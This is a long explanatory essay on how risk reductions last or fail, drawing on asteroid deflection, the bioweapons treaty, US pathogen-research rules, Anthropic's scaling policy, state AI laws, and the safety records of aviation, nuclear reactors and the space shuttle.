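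DART therefore proved that the method works on an asteroid of a size it could sensibly be used against, but not on those large enough to end civilisation. An asteroid a kilometre across would be about 300 times as heavy as Dimorphos, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by about a three-hundredth as much. Deflecting it would require a far heavier spacecraft, many launches or nuclear explosives, and probably decades of warning.

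#### Whether deflection could make things worse

Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro worried that someone might use a deflection spacecraft to cause an impact. They argued in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994) that, because large impacts are so rare, even a small chance of misuse might outweigh the benefit. Ord's figures give a rough threshold. A deflection system that could stop every impact by an asteroid of 1 to 10 kilometres would remove a risk of 1 in 120,000 this century. If the chance of someone using it to cause an equally bad impact were greater than that, the system would leave the world less safe.

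Misuse of asteroid deflection seems very unlikely with present technology. An attacker would have to find a large asteroid that already passes close to Earth, move it with great precision and wait years or decades for the result, while astronomers everywhere could watch its orbit change. A government capable of this would have faster weapons. The worry becomes more serious if countries build systems that can move kilometre-sized asteroids and keep those systems ready. Surveys reduce the need for this, since they would probably give enough warning to build a system after astronomers find a threat.

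### Three supports for a lasting reduction

Each reduction depends on a different mix of removing the source of the danger, lasting knowledge, and continued monitoring and enforcement. That mix determines what would happen if people stopped paying attention.

| Danger | What would last if all work stopped | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | No natural infections | Guards on the official stocks, fresh vaccine, checks on DNA orders |
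| Ozone loss | Substitutes and the factories that make them | Detection of illegal production, pressure on offenders |
| Large asteroids | Known orbits, accurate for about a century | The search for the rest, and the ability to deflect one |

Removing the source works best when the danger cannot start again by itself. Smallpox is the clearest example, because infections cannot occur without the virus. CFCs are different, since any competent chemical company could make them again, and some did when it was cheaper. Russia's conversion of weapons uranium into reactor fuel falls between the two.

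Knowledge takes little effort to keep once someone has gained it. Astronomers have to find an asteroid only once, although they do have to update its orbit over the centuries, and their catalogue continues to protect people after the telescopes close. Dangerous knowledge also lasts, so knowing how to rebuild a virus remains a threat after the last sample is gone. Knowledge gives lasting protection only against dangers that follow a predictable course. Astronomers can rule out an asteroid impact in 2080 by measuring the asteroid's orbit now, but no measurement today could rule out a war or a laboratory accident in that year.

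Monitoring and enforcement are the easiest to lose, because each government has to keep paying for them while nothing seems to be going wrong. But they can last for decades when cheating can be detected from outside and obeying the rules is cheap. CFC-11 met both conditions, because the gas spread through air that anyone could sample and the factories had a legal alternative, but a secret weapons laboratory may meet neither.

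## Rules and promises that were broken or withdrawn

Ord gives AI and engineered pandemics the largest shares of this century's existential risk, and much of the protection against both depends on people continuing to follow rules. A treaty bans biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The US government limits the research it will fund on dangerous pathogens, and officials have repeatedly rewritten those limits. AI companies have published policies on when they would stop development, and one company dropped its promise to pause less than three years after making it.

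### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members, now nearly 190 countries, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify. They also give up equipment for delivering germs or toxins as weapons. The treaty allows work on defences such as vaccines, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can depend on the purpose of its work as well as the materials it holds.

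The treaty provides no inspectors and no routine way to check whether members comply. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself. Nobody used this procedure until 2022, when Russia complained about the United States and Ukraine and the Council rejected its request for an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines for civilians. By the late 1980s, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

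In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues went to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The strip matched the direction of the wind on a single day, and livestock had died further along the same line.

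Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia let American and British experts visit some civilian sites but never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. The US government has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

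Yeltsin's admission came twenty years after the Soviet signature, while scientists reported the illegal CFC-11 emissions after about six years. To illustrate with invented numbers, a secret programme with a 5% chance of exposure each year has a 46% chance of staying hidden for fifteen years. If inspections raised the yearly chance of exposure to 30%, the chance of staying hidden that long would fall to about 0.5%.

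Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats. The treaty's members tried again in 2022 by creating a working group whose seven topics include compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

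The group has not yet agreed on its recommendations. Its eighth session ended in February 2026 with modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), and the chair circulated a new draft decision. The ninth ended in August with a brief procedural report, and the draft of the group's main report had reached its seventh revision by the end of that month, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The United Nations' *Session Program* lists the tenth and last session for 7 to 11 December 2026.

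CBW Events (2026) accepts that the treaty lacks institutions and formal verification, but describes an underlying success in that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though governments also have military reasons to avoid weapons that can infect their own side. Existential risk depends less on how many countries comply than on what the worst offender builds, so a ban that almost every country respects can leave much of the danger in place if one large power breaks it.

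### American rules on pathogen research

Some research, often called gain-of-function research, deliberately gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, usually to learn how it might evolve or how to defend against it. The US government pays for much of the world's biological research, so it can restrict this work by refusing to fund it.

In 2014, soon after several accidents at government laboratories and the discovery of the forgotten smallpox vials, the US government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them. The government lifted the pause after just over three years and began reviewing proposals case by case.

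| Date | What the government did | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Paused new funding for work on three kinds of virus | Tighter |
| December 2017 | Lifted the pause and introduced case-by-case review | Looser for those viruses, but wider in scope |
| May 2024 | Issued a broader oversight policy, to start a year later | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Ordered an end to funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and a replacement for the 2024 policy | Tighter, but with the details still to come |
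| September 2025 | Missed the deadline for the replacement | Uncertain |
| July 2026 | Issued the replacement | Tighter |

The 2024 policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities and other institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also required them to revise or replace the 2024 rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA. This screening is one of the remaining protections against a rebuilt smallpox virus.

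The deadline passed in early September with no new research policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The funding restrictions began before the full policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two earlier notices on carrying out the order, including one in June 2025 about terminating or suspending the research.

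Officials approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research whose risks to society outweigh its benefits, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the government's office for health emergencies. The policy also restricts work with certain foreign countries and institutions.

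The earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, while the new ones can apply to any biological agent. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions must check all their federally funded biological research and that an independent body will review borderline projects. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

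These rules still do not directly ban privately funded research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a group of agencies will consider whether to extend them and the government planned to implement the policy in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines the banned categories too broadly and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead.

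If Segal is right, a stricter rule could reduce the risk of a laboratory accident and increase the damage from a natural outbreak. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to show which is larger, so the rule changes in the table don't show whether the overall risk rose or fell.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards as AI capabilities became more dangerous, in tiers called AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to provide the safeguards. In a footnote, the company added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

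The restrictions had one narrow exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company might have loosened them in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, in October 2024, widened this exception.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also contains the wider exception. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Otherwise, it still had to pause training when it lacked the required security. If temporary measures failed, it would have to withdraw a released model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

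That version also removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the required security level, because Anthropic judged that the threats in question did not justify that protection. The company first applied this security level in the same month.

#### What changed in February 2026

The third version dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. In practice, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
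- The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth, and had made little progress on AI safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible.

The February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

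Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic previously began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them, but now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

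Some promises to delay remain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) says the company will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for its safety, and if Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Both promises require good information about other companies' unreleased work, and the first lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

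#### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says Anthropic was always free to revise the policy and that a voluntary industry pause was never one of his main goals for such policies. Meeting the expected requirements for future models would have meant pausing, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as burdensome. He doubts a pause would have persuaded anyone else to stop while the evidence of danger was still unclear. He also thinks rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can force a company to put its effort into the wrong precautions.

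Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes an Anthropic employee who told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear, and cites Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz thinks announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but he expects the change to make agreements between companies and governments harder.

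The wording of the 2023 policy supports the critics. An ordinary reader would have read it as a promise to pause, and its exception for an extreme emergency was far narrower than the reasons given in 2026. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

It is less clear how much the change raised the risk. Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely even under the old policy, but they believe dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies that had adopted similar policies might weaken theirs without publishing more about their risks in return.

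Karnofsky believes the old policy pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. But he doesn't think either the old policy or the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

### What the state laws require

California and New York have turned parts of these voluntary policies into law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

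SB 53 requires these companies to write, publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*; California Legislature's summary of the bill). New York also requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish and to report incidents to the state's financial regulator, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

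| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Serious incidents | Usually report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Companies still choose most of what goes into a framework, including how much risk to accept and which safeguards to use. Neither law requires a company to stop training a model because it has become too capable. A company can also weaken its framework, although in California it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The laws therefore make it harder for a company to abandon a promise secretly but do little to stop it from doing so openly. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers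 taking due care.

The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that lawmakers reduced the requirements after pressure from the technology industry. They also cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, so the publicity may deter it more than the fine.

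### Why the rules did not hold

Secrecy and competition can reinforce each other. Alibek later said he had believed the United States was also hiding a biological weapons programme. Inspections might have shown him that it wasn't, and might also have exposed the Soviet one. Anthropic acted openly, but it too justified its decision by what rivals might do. This fits the earlier models of AI races between firms that cannot observe one another.

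A secret violation is also harder to correct than an open withdrawal. Other companies and governments could read Anthropic's new policy on the day it appeared and decide how to respond. The Soviet programme made the world more dangerous for years while many people believed the treaty was working.

Changes of administration explain when the American research rules changed better than they explain whether the rules became stricter or looser. The Obama administration introduced the pause, and the first Trump administration lifted it under guidance that Obama's officials had issued days before leaving office. The Biden administration then wrote stricter rules, and the second Trump administration replaced them with even stricter ones. All of these were executive policies, which a president can change without Congress. State laws are harder to repeal, but New York's lawmakers weakened their state's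 law before it took effect.

The burden of keeping a promise also played a part. Anthropic kept the current safeguards, which it could provide at a reasonable cost, and gave up the promise that might have lost it its place in the industry. American scientists objected on similar grounds to the 2014 pause, which stopped some useful work on flu and MERS.

The evidence for fading memory is weaker. The 2014 pause followed laboratory accidents and ended after three years without a disaster, as one would expect if concern had faded. But officials had always described the pause as temporary, and had spent much of that time designing its replacement. The tightening of 2024 and 2026 came after the Covid-19 pandemic, which had renewed concern about laboratory safety. Fading memory can't explain Anthropic's decision, because no AI catastrophe had occurred.

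### When withdrawing a rule does not raise the risk

The end of a rule is a poor measure of risk if a better rule replaces it. The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus, while the reviews that replaced it could cover any pathogen likely to cause a pandemic. Anthropic's risk reports cover some unreleased models that it uses internally. Williams and Freund say that no other leading AI company explains its decisions about such models in a structured way.

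A weaker rule can also reduce total risk by more than a stricter one if it lasts longer. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a pause halves a danger for three years and then collapses. It reduces the summed annual risk by as much as eliminating the danger for a year and a half. A review system that removes only a fifth of the danger but lasts thirty years reduces it by as much as eliminating the danger for six years.

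That comparison works only if people follow the weaker rule. In the 2017 reviews, officials decided which proposals to send to the expert panel, which examined only a handful in its first few years. Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress, and outside review of its reports is compulsory only in limited cases. The new arrangements could still be safer than the old ones, but the evidence would have to be projects that reviewers stopped or changed and models that Anthropic delayed.

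## Aviation, nuclear reactors and the space shuttle: keeping accident rates low

Aircraft, reactors and spacecraft fail often enough for people to compare claims about their safety with actual accidents, whereas nobody can count the catastrophes that a research rule or an AI company's policy has prevented. Airlines have become steadily safer for more than fifty years. Serious accidents at nuclear reactors have been more frequent than engineers calculated, and NASA lost two space shuttles to faults it had already seen on earlier flights.

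### How flying became safer

Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures the chance that a passenger boarding a flight will be killed. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his worldwide figures.

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
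| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

An air passenger's risk of dying has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it each decade. At the 1968–1977 rate, about 14,000 of the nearly five billion passengers who flew in 2025 would have died. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, counted 387 deaths that year, or 78 per billion passengers, up from 65 per billion in 2024.

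The 2025 rate is slightly worse than Barnett's latest figure, but a single crash in India caused 260 of that year's deaths. Yearly totals vary widely, with only 72 deaths in 2023 (ICAO, 2025), so longer averages are more informative. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

Flying is much safer in some countries than in others. In the late 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a goal of cutting the death rate on American airlines by 80% by 2007. The risk per boarding fell by 98%, to one in 127 million in 2007–2015, according to Barnett's slides for the research group NEXTOR (2019). In 2018–2022, the risk in the countries with the worst records was still 36.5 times the risk in those with the best. Airlines everywhere buy planes from the same few manufacturers,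 so much of this gap probably comes from differences in training, maintenance, airports and government oversight.

Barnett measured the trend but did not prove what caused it. Several practices plausibly contributed. When an airliner crashes, the country where it happened must investigate, and other countries can use the findings. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in flight in 1954, investigators found that metal fatigue had started at the corners of openings in the cabin. Manufacturers have rounded their windows ever since. However, IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023.

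Airlines must also report many faults and errors that hurt nobody. In the United States, pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and they usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional.

Aircraft carry spare engines, computers and hydraulic systems. Backups help most when they fail independently, but their failures are sometimes correlated. For example, birds fly in flocks, so if one engine hits a bird, the other is more likely to hit one too.

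Regulators must certify a new design before it carries passengers. The FAA wants each critical system to run for a billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing one system for that long would take about 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and combine the results mathematically.

Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that these calculations cannot establish such low rates, because nobody can be sure that the tests include everything that matters. He thinks the predictions come true because new airliners closely resemble old ones that have already flown for many millions of hours. Manufacturers waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners. Because designs change slowly, the lessons of an old crash still apply to new aircraft.

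Concorde was a radically new design, and Downer counts one fatal crash in its roughly 50,000 flights. An airliner with today's average accident rate would have less than a 1% chance of a fatal accident over that many flights. A single crash is weak evidence, and other airliners also crashed more often then than they do now, but the comparison fits Downer's argument.

### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The model had made only about half a million flights, so its rate of fatal accidents was more than ten times the average for airliners.

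The MAX was an update of a 1960s design, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down, so the aircraft would feel like older 737s and airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. Boeing later made the software more powerful and left it out of the pilots' manual. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

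The usual protections were in place, but each was weaker than it looked:

- The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
- The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, and its own officials did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become.
- The Indonesian aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, when an extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew to overcome it. Their report to the maintenance staff left out much of what had happened.
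- After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

The MAX complicates Downer's point about stable designs. Boeing benefited from presenting the aircraft as familiar, which made it easier for regulators and pilots to overlook a new danger. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center compares the MAX case to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where operators misread their instruments and shut off cooling water that the reactor needed.

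American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the worldwide accident rate kept improving over the longer term. A good average can therefore hide a serious decline at one company. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers had not put its bolts back. Nobody died, but Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* notes that somebody probably would have died if the seats beside the panel had been occupied.

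### Calculated and observed reactor accidents

Engineers calculate the risk of a reactor accident with fault trees, which Barrett and colleagues later applied to accidental nuclear war. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compare this estimate with three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the calculated rate.

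Manufacturers claim much lower rates for newer reactor designs. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites calculations of one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for the French EPR and one in 2 million for the American AP1000. He counts eight such accidents at commercial reactors by the end of 2012, an observed rate of one in 1,906 reactor-years. His count includes some less famous accidents and treats Fukushima's three damaged reactors separately.

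Other estimates of the observed rate range from one in 3,704 (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) to one in 1,450 (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*). The number of accidents counted depends heavily on how much damage qualifies as a core melt and on whether Fukushima is treated as one accident or three.

Raju calculates from the accident record that reactors in general have almost certainly been less safe than manufacturers claim their new ones are. The accidents happened in older reactors, so they are weaker evidence about the new designs, but Raju argues that the gap between the record and the claims remains enormous even if safety has improved exponentially. The 1975 study allows a fairer comparison because it dealt with reactors of that period, although it covered only American ones and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. On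 that comparison, the study's estimate was too optimistic by a factor of four, or perhaps ten in the early years.

Reactor calculations have also multiplied the chances of separate failures as if they were independent. In 1966 General Electric put the risk of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million a year. It multiplied together the chances of three major subsystems failing, each put at one in a hundred a year. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of Fukushima's 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

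Analysts also leave out some causes of accidents. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the 1975 study did not allow for the inadequate instruments that misled the operators at Three Mile Island, and risk analyses of the time did not cover the kind of mistakes that operators made at Chernobyl. They class only Fukushima as an accident from a known risk, though others think analysts had underestimated that risk too. On their count, known risks have caused one core melt in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the predicted rate. The study was roughly right about the dangers it included, but most of the accidents came from dangers it had left out.

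Reactors have probably become safer, but the evidence is not strong. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, and Fukushima was the only such accident in the next 11,000. Even if the rate had never changed, at least two of three accidents would come that early about 18% of the time. Rose and Sweeting find few or no signs of learning, depending on which list of accidents they use. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, from Scientists for Global Responsibility, describes a large drop in costly accidents after Chernobyl, then a fairly constant rate. No core has melted in the fifteen years since Fukushima, but at Rose and Sweeting's estimated rate of core melts, about 440 reactors would still have about a one in six chance of going that long without one.

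Downer thinks the nuclear industry cannot copy aviation's success because there are too few reactors, and their designs vary too much, for experience to confirm the very low accident rates that engineers calculate.

### The space shuttle

NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011. It lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

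The space shuttle program lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 67.5. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to recalculate the shuttle's risk at earlier dates. It put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. At that risk, the chance of completing 24 flights safely, as NASA did before Challenger, is about 12%. Managers treated these early successes as proof of safety, though they owed a lot to luck.

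#### How departures from the rules became normal

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but it did as early as the second flight. Engineers studied the damage and decided that enough rubber remained, and NASA kept flying the shuttle.

On one shuttle flight, gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through when the bridge carries its expected load. He said such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

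He found the same pattern in the main engines. NASA's original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the operating time it wanted to approve. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA allowed blades to run up to the time at which inspectors had first found a crack. It defended this by counting only a broken blade as a failure.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people at NASA mostly followed their procedures and did not think they were being reckless. Each time a damaged part survived a flight, they came to accept that damage, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it.

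On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. NASA managers challenged the warning, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. A joint leaked the next morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

#### Why the reforms did not save Columbia

NASA stopped flying for 32 months, redesigned the joints and set up a new safety office. Hamlin found that the risk had hardly changed over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign cut the risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80% because more debris began to hit the shuttle after NASA stopped using Freon, an ozone-depleting CFC, to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank.

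The redesign fixed the O-rings, but NASA went on to treat foam much as it had treated the O-rings. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to hit it, yet foam came off on most flights. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. On the second flight after Challenger, debris damaged more than 700 heat-resistant tiles. Big Think asks whether the long run of successes that followed was partly luck.

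In January 2003 a large piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted satellite photographs of the damage, but managers did not pursue them. As the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered through a hole in the wing and destroyed the spacecraft. The official investigation found that the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding, and that budget cuts and a tight schedule had again put pressure on decisions. The safety office still existed after 17 years, but it had lost much of its ability to stop a flight.

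### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these technologies interact in ways that nobody fully foresees, which Perrow called interactive complexity, and trouble spreads too fast for people to stop it, which he called tight coupling. A nuclear reactor has both features. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department rarely reaches another before someone can correct it.

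Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make things worse by adding complexity. He also saw a conflict in how to manage such technologies, because unexpected problems call for people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling calls for strict central control. He concluded that countries should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Himal's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor* describes the same pessimism among several researchers who studied hazardous technologies.

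Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a power company with a nuclear plant, and aircraft carriers, where even a junior sailor can halt landings. According to what became known as high reliability theory, these organisations succeed because leaders put safety first, several people check each important task, staff train constantly and those closest to a problem can act on it. Because learning by trial and error would be too dangerous, they rely heavily on drills, simulations and small signs of trouble.

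The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Perrow said serious accidents were inevitable but did not say how often they would happen, and the Berkeley researchers did not claim that good organisations never fail. Both theories are therefore consistent with a rate of one accident every thousand years.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theories against the US military's handling of its nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory because the military had money, discipline and spare equipment, and none of its weapons had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan worked out what to expect under each theory, then searched official records for close calls and for signs of how commanders had responded.

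He found many more close calls than high reliability theory would suggest, including one in 1962 when a bear set off an intruder alarm and nuclear-armed fighters nearly took off. Safeguards caused some of them. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed nearby. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, much as they would have in a real attack.

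Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. He also found that commanders often blamed individuals or played down problems, so the military learned less from close calls than it could have. His evidence shows that money, discipline and spare equipment are poor grounds for assuming that the remaining risk is tiny. Other safeguards stopped every incident, so the evidence does not show how likely an accidental war was.

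### Learning when a single failure is too many

Airlines became safer by learning from crashes. Commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, and the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year (Downer, *Book Review*). Learning this way can take many failures, as it did with rockets. Benjamin and colleagues find that the failure rate of several early launch vehicles halved after about 40 flights. The curve they fit to one Soviet family of rockets starts at a failure rate of 72%, which implies about 20 failures in the first 40 flights.

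Aviation's success also depends on each crash doing limited damage. The world's airlines have one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, or about seven a year. If each of these destroyed civilisation, humanity would last less than two months on average, even at this low rate. Existential risk depends on the combined risk from every laboratory, arsenal and machine that could cause a catastrophe, so making each one safer may not help if their number grows faster than their safety improves.

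Aviation also has outside regulators, an advantage that may not extend to existential risks. The FAA could ground the MAX because it did not have to sell the plane, while NASA largely judged the safety of its own shuttle. A government that hides a weapons programme has no outside regulator. Engineered viruses and advanced AI also change faster than aircraft designs. Downer's explanation of aviation safety relies on decades of experience with similar aircraft, and neither of these technologies has such a history.

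People can still study near misses, components and smaller disasters. In a paper published two months after the Three Mile Island accident, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) combined near misses with expert opinion to estimate how often reactor cores would melt. Laboratories can count infections among their staff, and testers can order dangerous DNA sequences to see whether manufacturers refuse them. Covid-19 tested hospitals, border controls and vaccine factories without threatening extinction.

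American passenger airlines provide the best evidence that this kind of learning works. They had no major crash for almost sixteen years, between February 2009 and January 2025, so they had to learn mainly from incidents and from accidents elsewhere. Then an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing everyone on both. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come too close near the same airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years before the collision, and that officials had this data but had not acted on it.

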